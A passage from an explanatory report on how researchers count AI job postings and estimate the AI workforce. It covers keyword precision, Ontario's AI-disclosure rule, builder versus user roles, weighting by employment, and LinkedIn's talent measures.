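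These percentages are less reliable than those from a hand-labelled test. A topic model, software that groups texts by shared themes, sorted the adverts and could put each one in only one category. It also put some mentions of patient care under recruiting tools, so the estimate that around 70% of AI mentions in adverts for nurses and medical technicians concerned recruitment is probably too high.

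According to Axios' *The labor market's surprising bright spot* (2026), about one in 25 American job listings mentioned AI in January 2026. If a quarter of those still had no clear purpose, about 1% of all American listings mentioned AI without explaining what the worker would do with it. That is close to the 0.99% that Stanford HAI counted as asking for a machine learning skill in 2025. Cory Stahle, an economist at Indeed Hiring Lab, told Axios that many employers "don't necessarily know what they want to do with AI".

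Updating the list restores recall but creates a break in the series. Suppose the old list flags 1,000 adverts in 2024 and 1,200 in 2025, and a new one flags 1,500 in 2025. Comparing 1,000 with 1,500 gives growth of 50%, although the old list shows only 20%. Recounting 2024 with the new list is the safest solution. A researcher who no longer has the 2024 adverts can multiply the old figure by 1,500/1,200 to get 1,250, but this assumes that the old list missed the same proportion in both years. If the added terms were new in 2025, 1,250 is too high. Either way, the researcher needs a fresh labelled sample for the new list, because its precision will differ too.

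### How a disclosure law changed the count in Ontario

A change in the law can make a keyword list inaccurate much faster than a change in vocabulary can. In 2024, Ontario amended its employment law to regulate what employers put in public job adverts. According to the law firm Littler, the province issued the detailed regulations on 29 November 2024, effective 1 January 2026, giving employers 13 months to prepare.

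The Government of Ontario's *Requirements related to publicly advertised job postings* explains that employers with at least 25 employees must disclose in an advert if they use AI to screen, assess or select applicants. Each part-time worker counts as one employee, and a chain of small shops must count the staff at all its Ontario branches together. The definition of AI covers systems "ranging from simple to complex". Employers don't have to describe the system, so a firm can paste the same one-sentence disclosure into adverts for cashiers, pharmacists and programmers.

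That sentence contains the words that Indeed's AI tracker searches for. Indeed Hiring Lab reports that the share of Ontario adverts with AI-related terms rose from 9% in October 2025 to 28% in May 2026. The share began to climb faster ahead of the deadline, then rose sharply once the rule was in force.

| Share of adverts mentioning AI | October 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ontario | 9% | 28% |
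| Rest of Canada | 4% | 12% |

The average for nine other advanced economies was 7% in May and had been rising only gradually.

The pattern across occupations shows that employers had not suddenly tripled their demand for AI skills. AI mentions rose in all 48 occupations that Indeed Hiring Lab tracks, by a median of 18 percentage points and by at least ten points in 40 of them. A hiring boom for AI workers would presumably have been strongest in technology, but the increase there was close to the average, and some of the largest increases were in retail, pharmacy, and personal care and home health.

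Adverts for jobs in beauty, dentistry and veterinary services barely changed. Indeed Hiring Lab says this is because many salons and dental practices have fewer than 25 employees, which exempts them from the rule, and because they have less need for automated screening. The tracker's figure for an Ontario occupation now depends partly on the size of its employers.

The rule does not apply to jobs performed outside Ontario, yet the share in the rest of Canada tripled. Large retailers had started to include the disclosure in their adverts in other provinces too. A researcher who used the rest of Canada to estimate what would have happened in Ontario without the rule would therefore underestimate the rule's effect. The other advanced economies are a better comparison.

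If underlying mentions in Ontario had stayed at 9%, disclosures would account for 19 of the 28 percentage points, or about two-thirds. Indeed Hiring Lab therefore says that in Ontario, and by extension in Canada, the tracker now mainly measures employers' use of AI in recruitment. It probably understates that use, because of the exemptions and because some employers have not complied.

The rule sharply lowers precision. Suppose that before it, 52% of Ontario's AI mentions concerned developing or using AI, as in the American study. Those jobs would be 4.7% of all adverts. If that share stayed the same while total mentions rose to 28% of adverts, precision would have fallen from 52% to 17%. Applying the earlier precision to the May count would then give about three times the true number of such jobs.

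Researchers can avoid many of these false matches by removing the disclosure before they search. A program could, for instance, delete any sentence that mentions AI together with "screen", "assess" or "select" and "applicants". This rule would also delete a sentence about an engineer who will build AI to screen applicants, but such adverts are rare and usually name other AI skills. A list of specific techniques is less prone to false matches. The list by Acemoglu and colleagues omits the bare term "artificial intelligence", so the standard disclosure would not match it.

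The Government of Ontario also requires the same employers to state whether an advert is for an existing vacancy, which could help researchers exclude adverts with no existing vacancy.

### Separating builders from users

Once AI terms appear in adverts for every kind of work, a single AI share combines jobs that involve developing AI with jobs that only involve using it. According to HRD's *Singapore employers can't test for the AI skill they're hiring for*, the consultancy PwC analysed about 1.6 million Singapore adverts for 2025 and found that 5.3% required AI skills, up from 3.3% in 2024. Of these roughly 84,000 adverts, PwC classed around 82% (about 69,000) as AI user roles and the rest (about 15,000) as AI developer roles. Developer roles therefore made up just under 1% of all adverts.

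The line between AI users and AI specialists can move even within one organisation. PwC's Singapore analysis treats prompt engineering as a user skill, according to Md Nur's *Jobs requiring AI skills command pay premiums in Singapore*. PwC's *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2026) lists it with machine learning among the advanced skills that define an "AI specialist job". The same advert could therefore count as a user job in one analysis and a specialist job in the other. In the global report, specialist adverts grew by 68.9% between 2024 and 2025, while all jobs grew by 8.6%, but some of that growth may come from adverts for people who write prompts and don't build AI systems.

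Singapore's Skills and Workforce Development Agency divided the adverts by occupation instead. It studied more than 300,000 adverts a year, and AsiaOne's *About 60% of AI-linked job postings in 2025 were for non-tech roles* (2026) reports that 4% of those from 2025 mentioned AI. Of these, 60% were outside technology, most often in finance and accounting, construction, or maintenance. An occupation is only a rough guide to whether someone builds AI. For example, a web developer who uses an AI coding assistant has a technology job but is an AI user. This may be one reason PwC's user share is higher than the agency's non-technology share.

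The two sources also show different growth. The agency's share rose by 0.4 percentage points between 2022 and 2025, while PwC's rose by two points in one year. They used different samples and probably different terms, and readers cannot tell which is closer to the real change without labelled samples from both.

DSIT separated the groups in Britain by running three searches on Lightcast's job adverts from 2021 to 2023. "AI experts" have highly technical roles centred on AI, "AI specialists" can apply AI methods in a technical job, and "AI implementers" are a broad group that also includes people who work alongside AI tools.

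| Search | Adverts | Share of all adverts | Change from 2022 to 2023 | Median advertised salary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 54,805 | 0.21% | −47% | £62,700 |
| AI specialists | 118,017 | 0.45% | −29% | £55,000 |
| AI implementers | 448,484 | 1.7% | −38% | £50,400 |

Salaries are in the expected order, which suggests that the searches separate different levels of expertise, but the evidence is weak because no more than 30% of the adverts in any group gave a salary. The groups also followed different trends. Adverts for experts fell by almost half in 2023, a much steeper drop than in either of the other groups. DSIT suggests that firms may have turned to headhunters for these roles or trained existing staff.

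To find experts, DSIT required both a relevant job title, such as one containing "computer vision" or "data scientist", and at least one skill from a list. For specialists, DSIT didn't require particular titles, but it excluded those with words like "nurse" and "sales" and required the skill "Artificial Intelligence" plus another from the list. Requiring "Artificial Intelligence" was necessary because DSIT had listed every skill with "agent" in its name, including antiarrhythmic agents (heart drugs) and notary signing agents as well as intelligent agents. Otherwise, an advert for a paralegal who could also work as a notary signing agent could have counted as AI work.

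Like CSET's core and adjacent jobs, DSIT's groups overlap, so adding them together would count some adverts twice. Subtracting 118,017 from 448,484 does not give a reliable count of AI users either, because some adverts could match the expert search but not the specialist one. An advert for a computer vision engineer could do this if it lists deep learning but not "Artificial Intelligence" as a skill. A researcher who wants the groups to add up can give each advert one label, first identifying the adverts for builders and then sorting the remaining AI adverts.

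### Scoring skills by the company they keep

All the lists so far depend on someone's judgement about which terms belong. Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2022), in *Firm Investments in Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Changes in Workforce Composition*, argue that such lists include people whose work is only loosely related to AI and miss real AI skills that nobody thought to add. They instead choose only four core terms (artificial intelligence, machine learning, natural language processing and computer vision) and use job adverts to find which other skills appear with them.

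For each skill, they calculate a relatedness score:

relatedness = adverts that ask for the skill and also have a core term ÷ all adverts that ask for the skill

Babina and colleagues scored about 15,000 skills in Burning Glass adverts by how often each appears with a core term, which can be among the required skills or in the job title. A score of 1 means that the skill always appears with a core term, and 0 means that it never does. "Recurrent neural network", a type of AI model, scored 0.965, and Microsoft Office scored 0.003.

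An invented example shows how the score sorts skills:

| Skill | Adverts asking for it | Of which have a core term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommender systems | 400 | 320 | 0.80 |
| Python | 50,000 | 7,500 | 0.15 |
| Forklift driving | 20,000 | 20 | 0.001 |

Babina and colleagues kept the skills that scored at least 0.7, which gave them 67 terms. In the example, only recommender systems would qualify. Far more adverts list Python with a core term than list recommender systems with one, but most adverts for Python have nothing to do with AI, so the score excludes the keyword that caused so many false positives in the OECD test. The team then searched for the 67 terms in the profiles of American workers, including their job descriptions, patents and publications. They counted someone as an AI worker in any year a term appeared.

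A researcher can recalculate the scores each year, so new skills enter the list without anyone having to think of them. But a rare skill can score highly by chance. If only five adverts ask for it and four have a core term, it scores 0.8, although the true rate could easily be below 0.5. Requiring a minimum number of adverts would reduce this problem. The threshold of 0.7 is also a judgement, but it is easier to see than dozens of separate decisions about terms.

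The core terms are a bigger problem now than they were in the adverts from 2007 and 2010 to 2018 that Babina and colleagues used. "Artificial intelligence" then appeared mostly in adverts for specialists. Today an advert for an office assistant who can use ChatGPT is likely to mention AI as well, so "ChatGPT" could pass the threshold, and a list meant to find jobs building AI would also pick up jobs that only use it. Dropping "artificial intelligence" from the core terms should help, because such an advert is less likely to mention machine learning. In Ontario, a researcher would also have to remove the disclosure sentences first, because those sentences could raise the score of every skill that large employers ask for, including cash handling.

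Babina and colleagues' 2022 paper does not repeat the tests of whether the measure works, but refers to their 2021 paper, which contains several validation exercises and case studies of individual firms. Recurrent neural networks and Microsoft Office are reassuring examples, but they are easy cases. Skills that score just above or below 0.7 would be a better test.

### Taxonomies built with language models

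Language models can find terms that do not fit neatly into a list of named skills, such as descriptions of tasks. In *Building a Custom Taxonomy of AI Skills and Tasks*, Meisenbacher and Norlander used language models to organise what American employers ask for. They began with 590 keywords from seven existing sources, including the list by Alekseeva and colleagues, and searched about 32 million job adverts from 2024 and 2025.

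The search found 5.58 million sentences with at least one keyword. To remove noise, Meisenbacher and Norlander kept only sentences from adverts with three or more matches. This left 251,000 sentences, less than 5% of the total. Software then grouped sentences with similar meanings, and a language model gave each group a short label. The software merged near-identical labels and repeated the process to form broader categories, producing a taxonomy with several levels.

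Meisenbacher and Norlander tested the result on 10,000 adverts from December 2025, a month they had held back. Two other language models classified each sentence by whether it described an AI-related job skill. The researchers then used macro-F1 to measure how well similarity to the taxonomy's labels reproduced those classifications. An F1 score combines precision and recall into a number between 0 and 1, and the macro version averages the score for AI sentences with the score for all other sentences.

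The highest score among the 12 versions was about 0.71 when a sentence counted as AI-related if either model labeled it so, and 0.67 when both models had to agree. These scores are less impressive than they look because, when AI sentences are rare, a rule that flags nothing scores nearly 1 on the other sentences and 0 on the AI ones, for an average of almost 0.5.

The test also has no human labels. It measures agreement with two language models, so if both wrongly label "familiarity with AI" as a skill, a taxonomy that makes the same mistake gets a better score. Hand-labelling a few hundred of the test sentences would show how far to trust the models' labels. The same check would be a good precaution for anyone who uses a language model instead of people to label a whole sample.

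Starting from keywords also limits recall. A skill that never appears near any of the 590 terms cannot enter the taxonomy, and the three-match filter favours adverts full of AI vocabulary. Meisenbacher and Norlander tried to compensate by adding 746,000 sentences that closely resembled those they already had, but this mostly made the results worse. In one comparison, the versions with added sentences scored 0.54 to 0.56, while those without them scored 0.57 to 0.60. The taxonomy is probably most useful as a source of candidate terms, which a researcher can then test one by one on real adverts.

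### Matching adverts by meaning

Some adverts describe AI work without using any expected term, like the parcel company's request for an analyst to build models that predict late deliveries. Text embeddings can help find these adverts. An embedding represents a piece of text as a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. A program can therefore compare a sentence in an advert with the description of a skill even if they share no words.

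In *Artificial Intelligence and Skills*, Chen, Sun and Yuan (2026) applied this method to 14 million adverts from Chinese listed firms between 2018 and 2022. They matched the adverts to the 13,939 skills in ESCO, the European Union's standard classification of skills and occupations. One of their examples is a job that requires the ability to publish in leading international journals. The job needs English and academic writing, but a keyword search for those terms would miss both skills.

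Their procedure splits each advert into sentences. A classifier, trained on sentences that research assistants labelled by hand, discards those that don't describe skills, such as statements about pay or the company. The program compares each remaining sentence with every ESCO skill and assigns up to five skills with a similarity of at least 0.6, where 1 is a perfect match. The same filter would also help in a count of AI postings, because a well-trained classifier should remove both "we are an AI-first company" and Ontario's disclosures.

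Few labelled examples exist for nearly 14,000 skills, so Chen and colleagues had a language model write job-advert sentences that implied each one, then used these to train the matching program. This solves the shortage, but the program learns from a language model's imitation of employers' writing. Real adverts are messier, and the program could do worse on them than on the invented sentences.

Chen and colleagues varied the similarity threshold in their skill mapping and found that their main results held. Their conclusions therefore do not depend on one threshold, but this check does not measure how many individual matches are right. Their study also covers skills in general, and it measures firms' AI capability from patents. To count AI postings, a researcher would have to decide which ESCO skills count as AI and then label a sample of the matching adverts.

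The main errors to look for in that sample would be false matches. The sentence about late deliveries might match machine learning, but so might one about a planner who forecasts deliveries in a spreadsheet. Raising the threshold would remove some of these errors, but it would also lose some of the implied skills that make the method worthwhile. New skills are a problem for this method too. Chen and colleagues used the 2018 edition of ESCO for their main analysis so that changes in the classification would not look like changes in demand. A program that used the same edition on adverts from 2026 would have to match "prompt engineering" to the nearest skill from 2018 or leave it out.

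## Turning counts of postings into estimates of the AI workforce

Even a perfectly accurate count of AI postings would not show how many AI workers there are. A group's share of online adverts depends on its share of jobs, but also on how often its members change jobs and how often employers advertise those jobs online. Suppose 1% of a country's workers are AI specialists, who change jobs twice as often as everyone else. Employers advertise 85% of AI vacancies online and 50% of other vacancies. AI jobs then make up 3.3% of online adverts:

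AI share of adverts = (1 × 2 × 0.85) ÷ (1 × 2 × 0.85 + 99 × 1 × 0.50) = 3.3%

Economists can get closer to the true 1% by combining adverts with an employment survey. The adverts show how often employers in each occupation ask for AI skills, and the survey shows how many people work in that occupation.

### Hires without adverts and adverts without hires

Employers fill many jobs without an online advert, as the parcel company did when it moved Marc to its data team. *Understanding Online Job Ads Data* (Carnevale, Jayasundera and Repnikov, 2014) mentions career fairs and newspapers among the other channels, and the Washington State Employment Security Department adds union hiring halls. For AI work, referrals and headhunters probably matter more.

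One advert can also lead to several hires or to none. An employer might recruit five sales representatives through a single advert, or advertise for a software developer a year before a project starts, just to see who is available. Carnevale and colleagues had only anecdotal evidence of the second practice, but they associated it particularly with IT jobs, so it may be more common in AI than elsewhere.

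Adverts that lead to no hire distort the AI share only if their proportion differs between AI jobs and other jobs. If 20% of adverts in each group led to no hire, the AI share would stay the same. If the figure were 30% for AI jobs and 20% for the rest, an apparent AI share of 2% would really be 1.75%.

Reposted adverts cause a similar problem. Lightcast treats copies of an advert as duplicates for 60 days and then counts the next copy as new. According to Lightcast's *Job Posting Analytics (JPA) Methodology*, an employer who posted the same advert every day for a year would add six to the total. A vacancy that stays open for five months can therefore count three times, which inflates the AI share if AI jobs take longer to fill than other jobs. A data company's checks can also miss duplicates. In *AI in Demand*, a German study, Storm, Gonschor and Schmidt (2025) removed 13% of their adverts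 as duplicates, although their supplier had already removed copies within each website.

The number of adverts also changes when a data company changes its sources. In February 2025 Lightcast added national-level postings to one of its international products and revised the counts for earlier years. These changes raised the 2021 count by 63% in Austria and 13% in Australia, according to Lightcast's *Changes to Volumes in the Global Postings within Talent Analyst*. A researcher who compared an old download with a new one could mistake the increase for a hiring boom. In the United States, Lightcast attributed a rise in postings for June and July 2025 to new and restored job sites and better collection from existing ones. In November 2025 Lightcast introduced a new model for classifying skills, which could change the AI share even if the adverts stayed the same.

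Carnevale and colleagues recommend tracking trends with a fixed set of major job boards. This would lose few adverts, because 501 of the more than 15,000 websites Burning Glass searched at the time supplied 91% of the adverts it had collected since 2010.

### How much of the job market online adverts cover

Carnevale and colleagues estimated that American employers advertised 60% to 70% of job openings online. They started with the 1.6 million new adverts that Burning Glass found in June 2013. In another data series, about 60% of the adverts active in any month were new, so they estimated that Burning Glass had about 2.7 million active adverts. The government's survey of employers counted 3.9 million openings that month, and 2.7 million is about 70% of that. They considered 70% the top of the likely range because the ratio had been lower in earlier months.

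Coverage was much higher for jobs that required at least a bachelor's degree. Carnevale and colleagues put it at 80% to 90% for these jobs, compared with 40% to 60% for jobs that required a high school diploma and 30% to 40% for those in between. These estimates are rough because the government survey does not record education and about half the adverts did not state a requirement. Still, a gap this large would inflate the AI share of adverts considerably, since most AI jobs require a degree.

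The 60% to 70% is a ratio of two totals, and nobody matched individual adverts to openings. The survey counts only openings on the last business day of the month and leaves out jobs that start more than 30 days later, while the advert total covers the whole month. Carnevale and colleagues mention another collection of adverts, Help Wanted OnLine, that contained 28% more adverts than the survey had openings, so some of those adverts must have been duplicates, had no opening behind them or been for openings that the survey did not count.

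Lightcast says its monthly total has averaged 99.1% of the official number of American job openings since 2013. A close match doesn't prove near-complete coverage, because duplicate or empty adverts can offset missing openings. If employers advertised 70 of 100 openings online, and a data company collected those 70 adverts plus 30 duplicate or empty ones, its total would match the official one even though it missed 30 real openings.

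In Europe, online adverts can greatly outnumber hires. *Analyzing Non-Random Selectivity in Online Job Advertisements Using Eurostat Benchmark Data* (Lovaglio and Mezzanzanica, 2026) compared the EU's Labour Force Survey with adverts from Spain, Italy, Germany and France in 2022, and from an Italian website between 2013 and 2018. Adverts exceeded the number of people who had recently started a job by 40%, and a narrower count of new hires, which left out the self-employed and public administration, by 400%. A statistical model that allowed for the kinds of adverts likely to be missing reduced the excess by about half.

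To make this comparison, Lovaglio and Mezzanzanica had to turn a flow of new adverts into a stock of open ones, which measures vacancies rather than workers. Earlier studies had found that about 90% of adverts stay online for no more than two months, so they treated each as open for 60 days and assigned it to the quarter that contained most of those days. For example, an advert first posted on 10 March would count in the second quarter, because most of its 60 days fall after 31 March.

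Adverts may follow changes in hiring better than they measure its level. Lightcast reports a correlation of 0.87 between its British adverts and official vacancies over ten years, but two series can rise and fall together even if one is half the size of the other. Trends in adverts and labour demand can also diverge when the economy changes quickly. Lovaglio and Mezzanzanica cite Hershbein and Kahn (2018) as showing that online adverts overstated how fast American demand for labour recovered from the Great Recession. In Germany, Storm and colleagues found that new adverts fell by 30% between December 2019 and June 2020, while a representative survey of employers showed a 40% drop in open vacancies over roughly the same period.

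Estimates of AI work depend at least as much on the mix of jobs in the adverts as on the number of adverts. In *Burning Glass Technologies data use in policy relevant analysis*, Cammeraat and Squicciarini (2021) compared adverts with official employment by occupation in six countries from 2010 to 2019. They judged the data good overall, especially for high-skill occupations, but some groups, including farm workers, had too few adverts. They proposed weights to make the adverts representative of each country's occupations.

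Later OECD researchers compared online adverts with official vacancies, which are a closer match for adverts than employment is. Tsvetkova, D'Amico and colleagues (2024), in *How well do online job postings match national sources*, used Lightcast data from Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States. The adverts matched the official distribution considerably better across regions than across occupations or sectors. A map of all adverts may therefore be fairly reliable even when the mix of jobs is wrong. Vermeulen and Gutierrez Amaros (2024), in *How well do online job postings match national sources in European countries*, extended the comparison to ten more countries for 2019 to 2022.

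Other job-advert data have a similar problem with sectors. Indeed Hiring Lab's *Comparing Indeed Data with Public Employment Statistics* (2024) describes the mix of sectors on Indeed as very similar to that in national vacancy statistics, but some sectors had too many or too few adverts in every country.

### Weighting adverts by employment

Green and Lamby's *The supply, demand and characteristics of the AI workforce across OECD countries* (2023) sets out a way to correct for an unrepresentative mix of occupations. The method has four steps:

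1. Flag each American advert in Lightcast's data that asks for at least one skill on the list by Alekseeva and colleagues.
2. Calculate each occupation's AI intensity, the share of its adverts that have a flag.
3. Multiply the AI intensity by the number of people employed in the occupation, using a labour force survey, which interviews a sample of households.
4. Add up the results for all occupations.

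As a formula, for country c in year t:

AW(c,t) = Σₒ A(c,t,o) × E(c,t,o)

AW is the number of AI workers, A is the AI intensity of occupation o, and E is the number of people employed in it. The symbol Σₒ means adding up the products across all occupations.

In an invented country, the calculation looks like this:

| Occupation | Adverts | AI intensity | AI postings | People employed | Estimated AI workers |
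|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 20,000 | 8% | 1,600 | 100,000 | 8,000 |
| Statisticians | 3,000 | 30% | 900 | 10,000 | 3,000 |
| All others | 100,000 | 0.05% | 50 | 5,000,000 | 2,500 |
| Total | 123,000 | 2.1% | 2,550 | 5,110,000 | 13,500 |

AI postings are 2.1% of all adverts, but the estimated 13,500 AI workers are 0.26% of the workforce. Applying the 2.1% directly to the workforce would give about 106,000 AI workers, nearly eight times as many. The gap exists mainly because developers account for 16% of the adverts but only 2% of the workers.

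The weighted estimate does not depend on how many jobs each occupation advertises online, provided the adverts are typical of that occupation. Suppose employers in the "all others" group advertised twice as many of their jobs online, and 0.05% of their adverts still listed AI skills. The AI share of all adverts would fall from 2.1% to 1.2%, but the estimate of 13,500 workers would not change.

However, weighting magnifies keyword errors in large occupations. If the list wrongly flagged another 50 of the 100,000 adverts for other jobs, the AI intensity of those jobs would double and the estimate would rise by 2,500 workers, or 19%. The same number of false matches among the developers' adverts would add only 250 workers. Anyone using this method should therefore check the list's precision in retail, care and other large occupations, even though these contribute few AI postings. Ontario's disclosure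 sentences would greatly inflate the estimate because they appear in adverts for these jobs.

### Green and Lamby's estimates

Green and Lamby estimated that AI workers made up 0.34% of employment in 2019, on average across the OECD countries in their study, up from 0.07% in 2011. (The 2019 figure is from the main text; the abstract gives less than 0.3%.) National shares ranged from about 0.2% in Greece to 0.5% in the United Kingdom. In the United States, employers asked for AI skills in 0.78% of adverts, but weighting brought the estimated share of workers below 0.5%.

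Mathematicians, actuaries and statisticians had the highest share of adverts asking for AI skills, at 5.2%, followed by software developers at 4.9% and IT managers at 4.3%. These groups are broad, so an actuary who runs a pension fund and is unlikely to build AI systems counts in the same group as a statistician who does build them.

Green and Lamby applied American AI intensities to every country because the keyword list was in English and came from American data, and researchers had checked how representative Lightcast's adverts were in only some of the other countries. Using American intensities let them include more countries, but it also means that the estimates differ between countries only because the mix of occupations differs. The United Kingdom ranks above Greece because a larger share of its workers are in occupations such as software development. The estimates cannot show whether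 British developers are more likely than Greek ones to have AI skills.

The growth figures have the same limitation. Green and Lamby found that the AI workforce grew mainly because AI intensity rose within occupations, and much less because employment shifted towards AI-heavy occupations. Since the intensities come from American adverts, most of the growth they report for Germany or Italy reflects changes in those adverts.

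To see how much countries differ, they also classified adverts with a statistical program that learns which skills tend to appear alongside "machine learning". It does not need a full list of AI terms, so it is easier to use across languages. It classed 0.72% of American adverts as AI postings in 2019, compared with 0.53% in the United Kingdom, 0.44% in Germany and 0.10% in Finland. Finland's AI workforce is among the largest in the main estimates, and this result depends heavily on the use of American intensities. The classifier may also have missed Finnish AI postings, so it is unclear from these figures how much of the gap is real.

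Green and Lamby describe their estimates as an upper bound, partly because employers elsewhere seem to ask for AI skills less often than American ones. This holds only if the keyword list is accurate. They repeated the American count for 2019 with other researchers' methods:

| Method | AI share of US adverts, 2019 |
|---|---|
| List by Squicciarini and Nachtigall, two skills | 0.40% |
| List by Acemoglu and colleagues | 0.73% |
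| List by Alekseeva and colleagues | 0.78% |
| List by Squicciarini and Nachtigall, one skill | 1.38% |
| All adverts in occupations that could work on AI (Gehlhaus and Mutis) | 11.48% |

If every occupation's AI intensity changed in proportion to these totals, the average of 0.34% would fall to 0.17% with the strictest rule and rise to 0.60% with the loosest list-based one. The total in the last row is so large because a definition based on whole occupations includes every developer in the chosen occupations, whether or not the advert mentions AI.

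The method can also mislead for occupations in which employers rarely advertise online. Animal producers, such as livestock farmers, were among the ten most AI-intensive occupations. Green and Lamby suggest that farms post few jobs online and that the jobs they do post are more likely to need AI skills. Suppose a country has 200,000 livestock farmers but only 50 online adverts for them, one of which mentions AI. The AI intensity would be 2%, and that single advert would add 4,000 people to the estimated AI workforce.

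They report that about two-thirds of AI workers have a degree and 35% are women, but they never observed individual AI workers. Instead, they assumed that each occupation's AI intensity was the same for men and women and at every level of education. If women were 20% of developers but only 10% of developers with AI skills, the method would still put their share of AI developers at 20%.

### Whether adverts mirror existing jobs

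The calculation assumes that if employers ask for AI skills in 8% of this year's adverts for developers, 8% of existing developers have them. Green and Lamby say this assumption "has never been verified". The best support they offer is Hershbein and Kahn's finding that, in each American occupation, the average education employers required in adverts was close to that of people already in the job. This finding is reassuring about adverts in general, but it is weak evidence about a skill for which demand is growing fast, because the education an occupation requires usually changes slowly.

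When demand is rising, this year's adverts will usually ask for AI skills more often than the adverts through which current workers got their jobs. Suppose the invented country always has 100,000 developers, who each stay in a job for five years, and employers post 20,000 adverts a year to replace those who leave. Over the past five years, the share of those adverts asking for AI skills was 2%, 3%, 4%, 6% and 8%. Employers would have hired 4,600 developers with AI skills, but the method would apply the latest 8% to all 100,000 developers and report 8,000.

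Existing workers also learn new skills. If 3,400 of the other developers had learned to build AI systems since they were hired, the estimate of 8,000 would be right after all. Adverts cannot show this, because employers don't post them when existing staff retrain.

Estimates will also be biased if employers advertise some jobs within an occupation online more often than others, and weighting by employment cannot remove this bias. If employers advertised 90% of AI developer jobs online but only 60% of other developer jobs, an AI share of 8% in the adverts would correspond to about 5.5% of all developer vacancies. Growing firms also post more adverts for their size than stable firms, and Green and Lamby point out that the estimate will be too high if growing firms hire more AI workers as well.

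Employment surveys have errors too. Beech notes that the US household survey, which Green and Lamby used for their American figures, is hard to break down into occupations as specific as computer programmers. Its response rate has also fallen over the past decade, which may make it less representative. Using detailed occupations to separate statisticians from actuaries would leave fewer respondents in each group and make the employment totals less certain.

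A direct test would be to survey a representative sample of workers in each occupation about whether they build AI systems, and compare the answers with the adverts. The adverts could also be compared with counts from professional profiles, but those have their own coverage problems.

### Linking adverts to German employment records

Researchers can use governments' administrative records to see what happens to workers in places and occupations where employers want AI skills. Storm and colleagues combined 7.7 million German adverts from 2017 to 2023 with a 2% sample of social security records, which list workers' jobs and earnings. They searched the adverts for 275 AI skills, including German terms such as "maschinelles Lernen" (machine learning).

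They sorted both the adverts and the workers into 131 occupations and 141 commuting zones (areas in which people tend to live and work), rather than matching each advert to the person who got the job. For each occupation, zone and year, they calculated the share of adverts that asked for AI skills and assigned it to every worker in that group. A software developer in Munich would therefore be assigned the AI share of adverts for software developers in the Munich area, whether or not she knew anything about AI.

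AI postings made up between 1% and 1.5% of all adverts, but the average full-time worker in the sample was in a local job market where the share was 0.61%. The average share was 1.45% for workers in the most complex jobs and 0.10% for those in the simplest. Averaging across workers makes the same kind of correction as Green and Lamby's method, and also accounts for local differences.

The 0.61% figure would be an estimate of the AI workforce only if the mix of advertised jobs matched the mix of existing jobs. Storm and colleagues use it as a measure of local demand instead. It is higher than Green and Lamby's OECD average, but it comes from a different keyword list and covers later years. It also leaves out part-time workers, civil servants and the self-employed.

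Dividing adverts by occupation and commuting zone leaves few in each group. There are 18,471 combinations, so 7.7 million adverts over seven years come to about 60 per combination per year. If 1% ask for AI skills, the average combination has less than one AI advert a year. In 2023 only 16% of the combinations had any, but many of the others could still have had AI workers. Even national figures can be based on few adverts. Philology, the study of language, had the highest AI share of any occupation, at 28.59%, but only about 450 adverts in the whole period.

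Skilled jobs are over-represented in the adverts, so Storm and colleagues reweighted the adverts to match official employment figures and checked whether the national trend changed. It stayed much the same. AI demand rose until early 2020, fell during the pandemic, recovered in 2021 and then declined. This supports using the adverts to follow changes over time, although the reweighting could not correct for unrepresentative adverts within an occupation and region.

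They then tested whether rising local demand for AI skills affected workers' earnings and days employed. Local demand might rise because of other changes in the same area, so they predicted it from demand for the same occupation elsewhere in Germany. In their preferred analysis, doubling the AI share of adverts had no meaningful effect on the average worker. Workers in the most complex jobs gained about 0.65% in annual earnings, or €403, while other workers lost up to 0.3%.

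## Counting people with AI skills from professional profiles

Unlike job adverts and social security records, professional profiles show which individual workers have AI skills, at least for people who keep a profile and list their skills on it. LinkedIn publishes only aggregated figures from its members' profiles. Other companies, such as Revelio Labs, collect public profiles from the web and supply them to researchers, who can classify people individually, as Babina and colleagues did for American firms.

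### Who counts as AI talent

LinkedIn has more than 1.3 billion members. According to Stanford HAI, LinkedIn counted a member as "AI talent" for the 2026 AI Index if they had added at least two AI engineering skills to their profile or had ever held an AI job. An AI job is an occupation that requires AI skills, such as machine learning engineer or data scientist. One AI literacy skill, such as ChatGPT, is enough to make a member "AI literate" but not AI talent.

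Other publications use the same profiles but define AI talent differently. The OECD's note *LinkedIn data* counts only people in AI jobs. A web developer who lists PyTorch and computer vision is therefore AI talent in the AI Index but not in the OECD's figures. The AI Index's definition a year earlier, given by Kariuki (2025) in *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025*, accepted any two AI skills, so listing ChatGPT and Midjourney would have been enough.

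The engineering group is also broader than its name suggests. The full list that Kariuki published includes PyTorch and deep learning, but also "AI strategy", "AI productivity" and "chatbots". A management consultant who adds "AI strategy" and "AI productivity" to her profile would count as AI talent without building anything. Stanford HAI names both among the fastest-growing engineering skills in the United States. "Generative AI" appears in both the engineering and literacy lists, although LinkedIn describes the two groups as mutually exclusive.

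### LinkedIn's four measures

**AI talent concentration** is the share of a country's LinkedIn members who count as AI talent. Israel had the highest concentration in 2025, at 2.1%.

**AI skill penetration** is the share of an occupation's 50 most characteristic skills that are AI skills. LinkedIn identifies these 50 from members' profiles, using a formula that gives less weight to skills common across occupations, such as Microsoft Word. If four of the 50 for engineers are AI skills, penetration among engineers is 8%.

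To compare countries, LinkedIn adds up a country's penetration across occupations and divides by the global average for the same occupations. An invented country with two occupations shows the calculation:

| Occupation | AI skills in the country's top 50 | Penetration | AI skills in the global top 50 | Penetration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | 6 | 12% | 4 | 8% |
| Analysts | 3 | 6% | 2 | 4% |
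| Sum | | 18% | | 12% |

The relative penetration is 18 ÷ 12 = 1.5. It would be the same whether the country had 500 engineers or 500,000, so it does not measure the size of the AI workforce.

**The relative AI hiring rate** compares growth in the AI hiring rate with growth in the overall hiring rate. The overall rate is the share of members who started a job and added the new employer to their profile in the same period. The AI rate is the same share among AI talent.

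relative growth = (AI rate this year ÷ AI rate last year) ÷ (overall rate this year ÷ overall rate last year) − 1

The result can be positive even when the AI hiring rate falls. If the AI hiring rate drops from 2.0% to 1.9% and the overall rate from 2.0% to 1.7%, relative growth is 0.95 ÷ 0.85 − 1, or about 12%. OECD.AI publishes the same comparison as an index, in which 1.0 means both rates changed by the same percentage.

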